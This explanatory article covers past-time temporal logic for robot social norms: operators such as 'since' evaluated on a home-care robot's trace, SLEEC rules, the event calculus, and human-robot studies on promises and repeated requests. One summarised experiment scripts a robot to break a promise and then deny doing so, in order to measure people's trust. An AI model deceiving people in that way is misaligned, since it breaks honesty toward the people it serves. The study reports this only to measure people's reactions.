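# Past-time temporal operators for history-dependent social norms in robots

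## Norms, histories and the operators that look back

Past-time temporal operators are symbols of formal logic for stating what has happened up to a given moment. Temporal logic extends the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary propositional logic with operators that read roughly as "once", "since", "next" or "until", and a formula that contains them can be true at one moment and false at the next. Past-time operators matter for robots that live among people because many social norms apply only after something has happened. For example, a promise to bring tea creates an obligation that would not otherwise exist, though the kitchen may look exactly the same with or without the promise.

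A norm is a rule that makes an action required, forbidden or permitted for an agent. A norm is history-dependent if whether it applies now depends on earlier events as well as the present state. The formal literature often uses a more abstract definition. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) identifies a norm with a set of good runs, where a run is an infinite sequence of states that a system can pass through. The prohibition on taking drugs, for example, is the set of all runs with no drug-taking at any step. A history is a finite initial piece of a run. At any point in its operation, a robot has only a history, not a complete run.

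### A robot, a resident and ten steps

Take a home-care robot that looks after one resident. Six kinds of event can occur between them:

- promise: the robot promises to bring the resident something.
- deliver: the robot brings it.
- release: the resident lets the robot off the promise.
- ask: the robot asks to switch on its camera.
- refuse: the resident says no to the camera.
- invite: the resident reopens the matter of the camera.

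A trace is the sequence of steps the robot has gone through, with the facts and events true at each step. The examples throughout use the following ten-step trace.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | – | promise | ask | refuse | – | deliver | invite | ask | refuse | promise |

The robot makes a promise at step 1 and keeps it at step 5. In between, it asks about the camera and the resident refuses. The resident brings up the camera again at step 6, the robot asks again, and the resident refuses again. The robot makes a second promise at step 9, where the trace ends. The resident never releases the robot from anything in these ten steps. A step could list several events, but here each lists at most one to keep the arithmetic easy. The steps give only the order of events, so a second or a week could have passed between steps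 3 and 4.

### Operators for the past

An event name such as "ask" is true at a step if the trace lists that event there, and "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬) work step by step in the usual way. The past operators need a little more. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, start from two of them, called here yesterday (Y) and since (S):

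- Y a is true at step i if i ≥ 1 and a is true at step i − 1.
- a S b is true at step i if b is true at some step k with 0 ≤ k ≤ i, and a is true at every step j with k < j ≤ i.

The other two operators are abbreviations. Once, written O a, stands for "true S a" and means that a is true at some step up to and including i. Historically, written H a, stands for ¬O ¬a and means that a is true at every step up to and including i.

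On the trace, Y ask is true at steps 3 and 8, directly after the two requests. Step 0 has no predecessor, so Y ask and Y ¬ask are both false there. This makes it easy to put the negation in the wrong place when writing formulas. At step 0, ¬Y ask ("it is not the case that the robot asked at the previous step") is true, while Y ¬ask ("at the previous step the robot did not ask") is false. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) also includes a weak version of Y, which is true at the first step whatever formula it is applied to.

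O refuse becomes true at step 3 and stays true. The invitation at step 6 doesn't affect it, because no later event can change the fact that the resident once refused. By contrast, H ¬deliver is true from step 0 to step 4, becomes false with the delivery at step 5, and stays false.

Since is the operator whose truth value can switch back and forth. For example, (¬ask) S refuse is true when the resident has refused at some point and the robot has not asked after that. The formula is false at steps 0 to 2 because the resident has not yet refused. The refusal at step 3 makes it true, because k can be 3 and there are no later steps to check. It stays true through step 6. At step 7 the robot asks after the only refusal so far, so the formula becomes false. The second refusal makes it true again at step 8, and it is still true at step 9.

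The calculation at step 3 assumed that "since" includes the present step, both when looking for b and when checking a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* says that computer scientists usually include the present, whereas philosophers mostly use strict versions, in which b must lie in the past and a need not hold at the present step. The strict version of (¬ask) S refuse is true at steps 4 to 7 and at step 9, so it is true when the robot asks at step 7 and false at both refusals.

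Copying a formula from one literature into the other without converting between the strict and inclusive operators produces a rule that is off by one step, but the error is easy to fix. In *Notes to Temporal Logic*, Goranko and Rumberg (2024) define the inclusive operator from the strict one. The inclusive "a since b" is true when b is true now, or when a and the strict "a since b" are both true now. If time is discrete, the strict operator can also be defined from the inclusive one, by putting a Y in front of the inclusive "since" formula. They also warn that philosophical logicians often write the operator first and swap its two arguments.

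### Operators for the future

Each past operator has a counterpart that points the other way: next (X) for yesterday, eventually (F) for once, always (G) for historically, until (U) for since. On a trace whose last step is n, their truth conditions are these:

- X a is true at step i if i < n and a is true at step i + 1.
- a U b is true at step i if b is true at some step k with i ≤ k ≤ n, and a is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k.
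- F a stands for "true U a", and G a for ¬F ¬a.
- a W b, weak until, is true if a U b is true or G a is true.

Weak until drops the demand that b ever arrive. The table evaluates one formula of each kind on the robot's trace.

| Formula | In words | True at steps |
|---|---|---|
| Y ask | the robot asked at the previous step | 3, 8 |
| O refuse | the resident has refused at some time | 3–9 |
| H ¬deliver | the robot has delivered nothing so far | 0–4 |
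| (¬ask) S refuse | the resident has refused and the robot has not asked after that | 3–6, 8, 9 |
| X refuse | the resident refuses at the next step | 2, 7 |
| F deliver | the robot delivers now or later | 0–5 |
| G ¬invite | the resident issues no invitation from now on | 7–9 |
| (¬ask) U deliver | a delivery comes, and the robot does not ask before it | 3–5 |
| (¬ask) W deliver | the same, or the robot never asks again | 3–5, 8, 9 |

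A new step can change existing entries in the rows for the future, but not in the rows for the past. If the robot delivers at step 10, F deliver becomes true at steps 6 to 9 as well, and (¬ask) U deliver becomes true at steps 8 and 9. No entry in the first four rows changes, whatever happens at step 10. The trace so far settles the truth of a past-time formula, one whose only temporal operators look back. A future-only formula on an unfinished trace is evaluated as if the trace ended at the last recorded step. F deliver is therefore already false at step 9, even though the robot has only just made its second promise and has not broken it.

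Whether a temporal operator refers to the past or the future also changes what a formula requires. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a robot that must have a permit to be in a decontaminated room. Applying "once" to the permit means the robot must have obtained it beforehand, while "eventually" allows the robot to be in the room now and get the permit later.

### Breaches that show and breaches that never do

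Suppose the robot must never ask to switch on the camera, written G ¬ask, and it asks at step 2. It breaks the norm at that step, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. Norms like this are safety properties, which means that every run that violates one has a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant.

If the robot instead has a duty to deliver at some time, with no deadline, no finite number of steps without a delivery breaches it, because the robot could still deliver at the next step. Such duties are liveness properties, meaning that every history has some continuation that satisfies them. Leslie Lamport suggested the division between safety and liveness in 1977. Safety is usually summarised as "something bad never happens", and liveness as "something good eventually happens". In normative language, Alechina and colleagues describe liveness properties as "obligations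 without a deadline".

They illustrate each kind with a very small system. In the liveness example, the norm is F p, and the system can stay in its first state for any number of steps or move permanently to a second state, where p is true. Only the run that stays in the first state forever violates the norm, and no one can ever observe that whole run. In the safety example, the norm is G p, and the system chooses between two branches at the start. One branch keeps p true forever. On the other, p is true at two more states and then false forever. The violation appears at step 3, although the system took the wrong branch at step 1. A robot that waits for a violation to appear may therefore have lost the chance to avoid it some steps earlier.

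The same contrast appears in the violations that engineers find when they search a model of a system. *Bounded Model Checking for Past LTL* (2003) explains that a counterexample to a safety property is a finite stretch of behaviour, while a counterexample to a liveness property is an infinite path that runs into a loop. For the home-care robot, the loop might be a daily routine that repeats forever without a delivery. A designer can find that loop in a model before the robot leaves the factory, but the resident cannot find it from the trace alone.

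Past operators fit naturally into prohibitions. In *A hierarchy of temporal logics with past*, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (1995) use the requirement that no problem ever occurs without an earlier cause. In the present notation, this is G(problem → O cause), where → means "if … then". The robot's version might be G(refuse → O ask), which means that the resident never refuses a request that the robot has not made. This holds throughout the ten steps. If the resident had first refused at step 1, before any request, the formula inside the G would have been false at that step, revealing the breach immediately. The robot can check any norm of the form "at every step, this past-time formula is true" by evaluating only the inner formula as each step arrives.

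Adding a deadline moves a duty from one class to the other. If the robot must deliver within five steps of promising, it kept its first promise with one step to spare and will break its second at step 14 if it has delivered nothing by then. Everyday promises often have no numerical deadline, which is one reason they are awkward to formalise.

### From tense logic to programs and back

The philosopher Arthur Prior, who was interested in free will and divine foreknowledge, founded modern temporal logic. In *From Löwenheim to PSL and SVA*, Vardi quotes Prior's wife Mary's recollection that he woke her one night in 1953 to say that "one could make a formalised tense logic". He lectured on it at Oxford in 1955–6 and published *Time and Modality* in 1957. His logic had an operator P for "sometime in the past" and an operator F for "sometime in the future", both relative to an implicit "now". Some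 computer science papers still use P for "once". Hans Kamp added "since" and "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, with a theorem on how much the pair can express.

In this tradition, past and future had equal standing until the subject moved into computer science. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using temporal logic to prove that programs behave correctly, especially programs such as operating systems, which run without end and must eventually answer every request. His model of a system was general enough to cover what he called robot driving programs. He started from a tense logic with both past and future operators but kept only F and G, because he considered it "convenient and adequate" to work with the future alone.

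This was reasonable for Pnueli's purpose. He identified the present with the initial state of the program, and step 0 has no past, so Y a is false there and O a is equivalent to a. The home-care robot, however, has to decide what to do at step 9, with nine steps behind it.

According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), F and G could not completely describe even programs, and many richer logics followed, adding operators such as "next", "until" and "since". Orna Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Lenore Zuck argued for past operators in "The Glory of the Past" (1985). They extended the logic with operators over a past that has a first step, gave it a complete set of axioms and a decision procedure, and used a normal form to sort formulas into safety and liveness by their syntax. Reynolds continued this line of work in *More Past Glories* (2000).

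Ten years after "The Glory of the Past", Laroussinie and Schnoebelen found that most theoretical work in computer science still used only future operators. They called this surprising, since computer scientists recognised how useful past operators could be. Lidell and Piterman observe in 2026 that most existing methods for turning temporal formulas into automata cannot handle past operators. Researchers who study norms have been more receptive. De Giacomo and colleagues list rules for multi-agent systems among the areas in which researchers have argued for logics of the past, with papers going back to 2005.

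## When a rule about the present state is not enough

A rule of the form "if condition, then action" is easier to write, test and explain than a formula that uses "since". If the condition refers only to the present state and event, the robot doesn't need to keep a record of the past, which could contain errors. A designer should therefore check whether a norm needs history before using past operators.

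### The same-state test

No rule about the present can express a norm if two histories end in the same observable state, with the same present event, but leave the robot with different permissions or duties. The rule would have to give two answers for the same input. In symbols, let obs(h) be what the robot can observe at the last step of history h, and let N(h) be the set of moves the norm allows next. The norm is static if N(h) = N(h′) whenever obs(h) = obs(h′). One counterexample shows that a norm is not static, but proving that it is static requires an argument that covers all pairs of histories.

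The ten-step trace contains two such pairs. At steps 0 and 4, nothing happens and the camera is off. The robot may ask about the camera after step 0 but not after step 4, because the resident refused at step 3. The second pair, steps 3 and 8, concerns the promise. The resident refuses the camera at both steps, but the robot still owes a delivery at step 3 and owes nothing at step 8.

| Norm | Two histories | Shared present | What differs |
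|---|---|---|---|
| Do not repeat a refused request | The resident refused the camera; the robot never raised it | Camera off, resident reading | Whether the robot may ask |
| Keep a promise to bring tea | The robot brought the tea and the resident washed the cup; the robot has not brought it | Resident in the armchair, no cup | Whether the robot must bring tea |
| Greet the resident once a day | The robot greeted the resident at breakfast; it has not met the resident today | Both in the hallway | Whether the robot should say hello |
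| Do not enter an occupied bathroom | Any two | Someone in the bathroom | Nothing |

In the second row, a static rule such as "if there is no cup, bring tea" gives the right answer while the cup is on the table, because the cup happens to be evidence that tea was delivered. Once the resident has washed up, the cup is gone and the same rule sends the robot back with more tea.

The bathroom norm is static only if the robot can observe whether the bathroom is occupied. If the door is closed, the robot may have to infer this from having seen someone enter and not leave since, which is written (¬leave) S enter. A better sensor would remove the need for history here, but no sensor could detect from the present state of the living room that the resident said no an hour ago.

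A complete description of the world might make every norm static, since it would include the resident's present memory of the refusal. The robot cannot observe that memory, but adding the right record from its own memory to the observable state makes all the norms in the table static.

Planning researchers use this method deliberately. They call a reward Markovian if it depends only on the latest state and action. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes two earlier proposals for rewards that depend on more, one of which, from 1996, used a temporal logic of the past. Both proposals add information about the past to the state to make the reward Markovian. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) does the same for norms written with future operators. Its penalty for violating a norm is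 roughly the number of steps one would have to delete from the robot's behaviour to make it compliant. The original state alone does not determine the lowest penalty the robot can expect, but it does once it is extended with the position of a small automaton for each norm.

### What SLEEC rules read, and when they read it

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) are a current notation for the norms of robots and other autonomous systems. Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for drawing them up with ethicists, lawyers and other experts in 2022, and several groups have since built languages and tools around them. The basic form is "when trigger then response unless condition". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this rule for a robot that helps a person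 with mild impairments at home:

> when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

The capitalised names are events. The condition userOccupied is a measure, a value the robot reads from its own software when needed. In Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues' *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a programming environment for such rules, designers declare each measure with a name and a type, such as true/false or a number. The declaration does not define the measure in terms of earlier events.

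It is clearest that the rules depend only on the present state when they are translated into ordinary logic. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work through a rule about curtains. If the user asks for open curtains and is dressed, the robot must open them. If the user is undressed, it must refuse and explain, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them. The robot derives its obligation from three facts it senses (asked, dressed, distressed), so the same values always give the same obligation, whatever happened before. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, replace "distressed" with a degree between 0 and 1, computed from signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, which describes the present more precisely but adds nothing about the past.

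SLEEC rules do carry time-limited obligations from one step to the next. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the meaning of the rules over traces in which each step has events, a value for every measure and a clock time. If a trigger at time τ requires event e within t, then e must happen between τ and τ + t. "Not e within t" bans e for the same interval. The robot reads the rule's condition and the length of the interval when the trigger occurs.

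Suppose the steps of the trace are an hour apart and the refusal norm is "when Refuse then not Ask within 24 hours". The refusal at step 3 starts a ban that lasts until step 27. The resident's invitation at step 6 does not end the ban, so the robot breaks the rule by asking at step 7, although the resident has just brought the matter up. A limit of three hours would allow the request at step 7, but it would also allow it if the resident had said nothing since refusing. An "unless" clause doesn't help, because the robot evaluates it at step 3, before anyone knows whether an invitation will come. Adding another rule doesn't help either, because a trace must fulfil every rule in the set, so a new rule can only forbid more.

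Promises with deadlines fit better. The rule "When Promise then Deliver within 5 hours otherwise Apologise" covers the robot's first promise, which it kept after four hours. But if the resident had released the robot from its promise at step 3 and it had then not delivered, the rule would still require an apology.

An emergency rule from Calinescu and colleagues has the same limitation. If the robot finds the user on the floor, it must call for support within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. A second rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off soon after the user declines help, the robot cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This resolves the conflict, but surely a smoke alarm should lift the ban outright, and so should a change of mind by the user.

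### Rules that already depend on the past

Some SLEEC rules still contain conditions about history. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that makes a robot follow such rules while it runs. Their example is a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and diet. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already done so, it instead asks on its screen how they would like to continue. The patient can be resting after the same number of repetitions in both cases, so the robot can't choose its response from the patient's present state alone.

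The software evaluates the rules in an abstract state machine, a formal model that computes step by step. The model clears its outputs at each step, but it also has internal state, which could record that the robot has encouraged the patient. In the experiments, however, the software received the conditions as inputs. De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random values for the conditions, and the software chose the expected obligation every time. This is good evidence that the robot does the right thing when "already encouraged" is true, but the experiments did not test whether the condition is true exactly when the robot has encouraged the patient. The real robot cannot use timed bans instead yet, because the prototype does not implement time limits.

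Another rule in the same set, about a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm, shows how such a condition can go wrong. As printed, the robot asks for permission to keep the door open, unless it has not asked, in which case it does nothing. Later clauses take priority, so a robot that starts out without having asked will never ask. The "not" is probably a mistake, since two companion rules take over once the robot has asked. Random inputs cannot expose the problem, because many of them set "permission asked" to true.

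### What a flag leaves undefined

A designer can write the refusal norm for the home-care robot in the same way, with a stored true/false value, or flag:

> when CameraNeeded then AskCamera unless hasRefused then WorkWithoutCamera

This rule can produce the right behaviour on the whole trace, depending on how code outside the rule sets and clears hasRefused. At least three definitions would fit that name.

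| Meaning of hasRefused | Formula | True at steps |
|---|---|---|
| The resident has refused at some time | O refuse | 3–9 |
| The resident has refused and has not reopened the matter after that | (¬invite) S refuse | 3–5, 8, 9 |
| The resident has refused and the robot has not asked after that | (¬ask) S refuse | 3–6, 8, 9 |

Before asking at step 7, the robot checks the value from step 6. Only the second definition lets it ask, which is correct after an invitation. Under the first, one refusal permanently bans the robot from asking. Under the third, a robot that wrongly asks again clears the flag by asking, and may then keep asking until the resident refuses again. An ethicist who reviews the SLEEC rule sees the same text under all three definitions.

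With a past-time formula, the reviewer can see which event starts the refusal and which lifts it. The robot can evaluate the formula without searching its whole trace, because a compiler can turn (¬invite) S refuse into a flag that is true if the resident refuses now, or if it was true at the previous step and the resident issues no invitation now. This flag takes one bit of memory, the same as a flag written by a programmer. A rule base with well-chosen flags can therefore do everything that past operators can, but a past-time formula also gives a definition that people can read and software can check.

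The larger benefit may be in checking the rules. Feng and colleagues built a tool that searches for traces in which a robot obeys all its rules and still does something undesirable. Applied to 233 rules for nine systems, it found 38 such gaps that the rules' writers accepted as real. Suppose a designer uses it to look for repeated requests after a refusal. The tool's logic lets a measure take any value at any step, so the tool can produce a trace in which the resident refuses, hasRefused is false a moment later, and the robot asks again. The report is correct, since no rule excludes this trace, but the designer learns little from it about the actual robot. If the designer adds the formula as a definition of hasRefused, such traces disappear, and any that remain point to faults in the norm itself. A definition would also expose the slip in the warm-room rule. If "permission asked" means "the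 robot has asked at some time", a search from the first step finds that the robot never asks.

### Facts that persist until something ends them

The event calculus, like Since, makes the starting and ending events explicit. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in the 1980s as a set of axioms about fluents, which are facts that change over time. *Knowledge Authoring for Rules and Actions* (2023) uses a simplified version whose central rule is that a fluent holds at time T₂ if some event started it at an earlier time T₁ and no event ended it between T₁ and T₂. For the refusal, the designer adds that "refuse" starts the fluent and "invite" ends it.

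This is almost the definition of (¬invite) S refuse, except that the starting event must lie strictly in the past and an ending event takes effect only afterwards. On the trace, the fluent holds at steps 4 to 6 and at step 9. The matching formula is Y((¬invite) S refuse), which gives the value just before the present step's event. The robot needs this value to decide whether to ask.

The persistence comes from a principle of inertia, which *An Event Calculus Production Rule System* (2015) describes as the tendency of things to persist unless some event affects them. A practical advantage is that each event has its own entry. If the care home decides that a doctor's order also lifts a refusal, the designer adds one line, whereas with a formula the designer has to edit the left side of the "since". The disadvantage is that the full definition may be scattered over many lines.

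*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) applies the same idea to obligations in a related formalism. A fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to have it locked, and the obligation persists until something explicitly ends it.

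What should end an obligation or a ban depends on the norm, and existing systems handle it differently. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), a prohibition ends when the agent has complied with it for its full period or when the agent violates it. The second condition would be a poor choice for a refused request because, as with the third definition of hasRefused, a robot could free itself from the ban by breaking it.

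*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in a logic called DeoTEL. Its main device is the repeater, a symbol that is true while a norm is in force. The repeater carries over to the next step unless a listed stopping condition is true now or another rule cancels it at the next step. In the paper's example, a person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative, but the end of a lockdown cancels the duty early. Someone who leaves quarantine for an hour has violated the obligation but is still under it.

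For the home-care robot, a refusal would start a repeater for the ban on asking. If "invite" is a stopping condition, the ban still applies at the step of the invitation, so it is in force at steps 3 to 6, 8 and 9. If "invite" cancels the repeater, the ban is in force at steps 3 to 5, 8 and 9, which are exactly the steps where (¬invite) S refuse is true.

DeoTEL goes beyond "since" by representing the obligation itself, along with its fulfilment or violation. Soldà and colleagues chose repeaters rather than obligations that require a whole temporal formula to be true. With such obligations, having to pay by January would logically imply having to pay by February, by March and so on, so one payment would fulfil countless obligations that nobody had imposed. With a repeater for a promise to deliver by a deadline, the robot has one obligation, which it fulfils or violates once and which a release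 can cancel.

Deciding whether an arbitrary set of DeoTEL formulas has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the input. The problem is considerably easier for a restricted fragment that covers all the paper's examples. The difficulty lies in reasoning about all possible traces, not in following one repeater along one trace. As of 2025, Soldà and colleagues had not implemented the logic.

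### When a plain flag is better

A flag is the better choice when the relevant event is not in the robot's trace. For example, a resident may have refused cameras on an admission form months before the robot arrived, and a relative may lift the refusal by telephone. The formula O refuse is false on such a trace, and no other formula over the robot's own events can detect the refusal, but a measure that reads the care home's records can.

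A flag is also enough when one event sets it, nothing clears it, and a single piece of code uses it. For example, if the robot should introduce itself to each visitor only once, a reviewer would learn little more from the formula O introduce than from the name hasIntroducedItself. Other conditions are not defined in terms of events, such as a trained classifier's estimate that the resident is tired of a subject.

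There is more reason to use a formula when several events can end the condition, several rules share it, or someone other than the programmer has to approve it. The designer can then leave the SLEEC rule as it is, with hasRefused in its "unless" clause, and define that measure as (¬invite) S refuse.

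## What people expect after a promise or a refusal

Under the formula (¬invite) S refuse, only an invitation lifts a refusal, however much time passes. The designer cannot derive this rule from logic, because it depends on what people expect. For promises, the designer has to decide which of the robot's utterances count, who can release the robot, and whether a breach ends the promise or leaves it in force. For refusals, the designer also has to decide whether the robot may ask once more before giving up.

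Experiments with robots help answer some of these questions, but often only indirectly, because most measured trust or compliance and did not ask people what the robot ought to do.

### Relying on a robot's promise

In 2019, 162 students at the University of Pisa played a game about trust. Each student could end the game and take €5, or let a partner decide the outcome. The partner could then keep €14 and give the student nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that paid the student €12 with probability 5/6. Rolling therefore gave the student €10 on average, twice the safe option. The partner was a humanoid robot with a woman's face, a human actress, or a box that lit up and talked. Before the student chose, the partner either promised to roll or said something non-committal.

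The promise made no significant difference with any of the three partners taken separately. It did make a difference among students who rated the partner as very human-like. Of those who played with the actress, 86% trusted her after a promise and 53% after an empty message. With the robot, the figures were 100% and 85%, a difference that is only suggestive in groups this small.

So a designer shouldn't assume that every resident who hears "I'll bring your tea" will count on it. But the game measured whether people relied on promises, and a robot can owe tea to a resident who doubts it will come. The game also made it unusually easy to hide a broken promise, because a student who received nothing could not tell whether the partner had refused to roll or had rolled and been unlucky.

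### When the robot breaks its word

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don’t Believe You* (2019), had 82 people aged 18 to 32 play ten rounds of a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before round 3, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. It then used it. In half the sessions Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and in the other half it cheered. After the round it either apologised or denied having done it. In round 4 the participants received a power-up of their own and could freeze Echo in return. This is how many did:

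| Echo's reaction | Then apologised | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button" | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Cheered | 30.0% | 60.0% |

The combination of cheering and denial stands out, although its difference from cheering and apologising falls just short of statistical significance. The effect of cheering did not last. At the two later opportunities to retaliate, participants who had heard Echo cheer were no more likely to do so than those who had heard it blame the button.

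In the questionnaire after the game, participants rated the statement that Echo had lied to them at 5.56 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Even those who heard Echo blame a wrong button press and apologise rated it 5.05. People seem to count a promise as broken when the robot does what it promised not to do, whether or not it meant to. The event that marks a breach should therefore not depend on the robot's intentions, though what the robot says afterwards probably should.

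Twenty of the 82 participants agreed afterwards that they had promised in return not to freeze Echo, and 90% of them never froze it, compared with 51.6% of the others. Sebo and colleagues point out that one might have expected these participants to feel released once Echo broke its own promise. The result is weak evidence against a rule that one side's breach automatically frees the other, because the experimenters did not assign anyone to make a promise, and people who readily make promises may be more trusting. Keeping the promise also required little sacrifice, since the alternative power-up earned more points on average.

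Unlike a promise to deliver tea, Echo's promise to refrain cannot be fulfilled by a single act, and this difference matters for the encoding. The promise binds until the game ends or someone lifts it, and the robot can break it more than once.

### Promising to do better

A robot that has made a mistake can promise to improve, but it does so just when people have reason to doubt it. Esterwood and Robert tested this in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022) with 100 people who checked boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes and got the third, sixth and ninth wrong. After each mistake it apologised, denied the mistake, explained it, promised to improve, or kept silent, depending on the group.

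Across all participants, the choice of response did not significantly affect how much trust fell after any of the three mistakes. After the second mistake, promises limited the loss of trust among people who liked the idea of working with robots, but were possibly the worst response for people who did not. This pattern did not appear after the first or third mistake. With 20 people per group, one significant result out of three is weak evidence for tailoring promises to the listener.

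The robot said, "I'll do better next time and get the right box". If "next time" means the next box, the robot kept its promise by getting box 4 right. If it means every box from then on, the robot broke its promise at box 6. The questionnaires measured trust but did not cover which reading participants had in mind. A designer who wants to log a "promise" event has to choose a reading, because it determines the step at which the promise stops being open.

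Earlier findings on such promises were also mixed. Esterwood and Robert review one experiment in which a promise repaired trust only when the robot added an explanation, and another in which a promise made the robot seem more benevolent but no more capable or honest. In a later online experiment with 400 people and the same warehouse task, apologies and denials worked better on people who thought the robot had feelings. Whether people thought it had intentions made no detectable difference to how well any of its responses worked, including promises. This is odd if a promise works by conveying an intention.

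*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study in which a robot failed repeatedly because its words did not match its other signals. Trust was significantly lower when the robot made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology, which commits it to less. In an experiment with 240 people, neither promises nor any of the other responses had fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to *Robot* (2023), a news release from the University of Michigan School of Information.

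More recently, Kostakos and Johal studied repeated robot failures in a physical task with 54 people. Trust depended on the robot's earlier failures as well as the current one. This suggests that people also remember a robot's history, and their memory may differ from its log. If a robot closes its record of a promise when it apologises, the person may still remember the breach.

### Asking again

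Most experiments on repeated requests concern a robot asking a person to move out of its way. People may obey such a robot without finding its behaviour acceptable, and acceptability matters more for a norm.

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) compared fifteen ways for a cleaning robot to get people to comply with its requests. It reports two online experiments, one set in a train station (61 participants) and one in a home (93 participants). The friendly and neutral strategies were more acceptable and more effective than the negative ones. Threats and commands frightened some people or provoked them to resist.

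A virtual-reality experiment then added a second request. Fifty-seven people, most of them psychology students, sorted dishes in a virtual kitchen until a humanoid robot came in to clean the floor where they stood. The robot appealed to them politely, pointed out the benefit of a clean kitchen, or ordered them to move. If they had not stepped aside after ten seconds, it tried another of these approaches. A control group heard only that the robot would like to continue cleaning. Everyone went through the scene twice.

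About 40 to 60% of participants gave way, and no sequence of requests did significantly better than the others. A polite appeal followed by a command got 10 to 20 percentage points more compliance than the control condition, but with seven to nine people per group, this amounts to one or two people. At least on the first encounter, participants found the robot more acceptable, polite and trustworthy when it did not open with a command. People who moved after a single appeal also rated it as more acceptable and polite than people who went on to receive a command, though they may have liked it more from the start. One participant who received the appeal and then the command explained that she complied because the robot would otherwise have kept bothering her for another five minutes, so her compliance does not show that she found the second request acceptable.

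This experiment comes closest to a repeated request, but it is a poor guide to the camera norm. Instead of saying no, the participants carried on sorting dishes for ten seconds, and about half of them later said they had hesitated over their decision only in the first trial. In two of the six groups, nobody heard a second request in that trial. A robot that needs someone to move is also in a different position from one asking permission to film them.

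Repeated requests over a longer period do not necessarily tire people. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022), in *It Will Not Take Long!*, followed 103 people through six online encounters with a household robot, spread over two sessions. The most effective approach was to play down the size of the request and thank people who complied. A robot that did this also came to seem more trustworthy over time. But overall compliance rates do not show whether people who refused one request wanted the robot to ask again on the next occasion.

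*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings? (2025)* reports what several groups with a stake in elder care thought a robot should do when it reminds a resident of a therapy session and the resident refuses. Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate the resident before accepting the refusal. All groups agreed that the resident's autonomy takes priority over care, and one relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Support for asking once more therefore came mainly from people the robot would not be asking. It also rested on the therapy's benefit to the resident, and a request to switch on a camera may not have such a benefit.

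### Changing one's mind

A resident can also say yes and later regret it. The closest recent evidence comes from two studies of control over automation, though neither tested withdrawn consent. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) compared three ways for a system to log medication: asking for confirmation each time, logging automatically with an option to undo, and running fully automatically. They had 53 participants and interviewed 11 older adults. The fully automatic version interrupted people less but scored lower on autonomy, trust and dignity, and participants preferred automation that saved effort but let them correct it. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid likewise found that people trusted a robot more when they had more control during a conflict, while its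 explanations made no significant difference. These findings suggest that residents should be able to withdraw consent to the camera easily, and that a polite explanation does not replace a way to turn it off.

Studies of robot memory have so far tested robots' performance more than people's expectations. In *CarryOn (2026)*, a robot had to prepare a sandwich according to preferences that a user had stated in an earlier conversation. All 24 of the subtasks it started were correct when the preferences stayed the same, but only 20 of 24 were correct after the user revised them. An invitation that lifts a refusal is a revision of this kind, so a robot might remember the refusal but miss the invitation. *LUDIUS (2026)*, a benchmark for robots in everyday social situations, includes household rules that the robot was given earlier and must still follow during a new request. Its pass criteria reflect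 its designers' view of good behaviour. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 tests how people react to a robot that remembers their refusal.

### Settling the terms

The evidence is uneven, and on two of the terms there is none.

| Term | What the experiments support | What the designer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Promising to improve and failing again can cost more trust than an apology | Which phrases count, and how far "next time" reaches |
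| Breach | People tend to feel lied to even if the robot blames an accident | Whether the original duty continues |
| Release | Nothing: no experiment examined who may release the robot | Whether anyone besides the resident can do it |
| Refusal | Ten seconds without a response may be hesitation | Whether silence counts as a no |
| Lapse | Nothing: no experiment compared waiting times | Whether time alone ever lifts a refusal |
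| One more request | A polite opening is more acceptable than a command; residents stress encouragement less than others do | For which requests, if any, the robot may try again |
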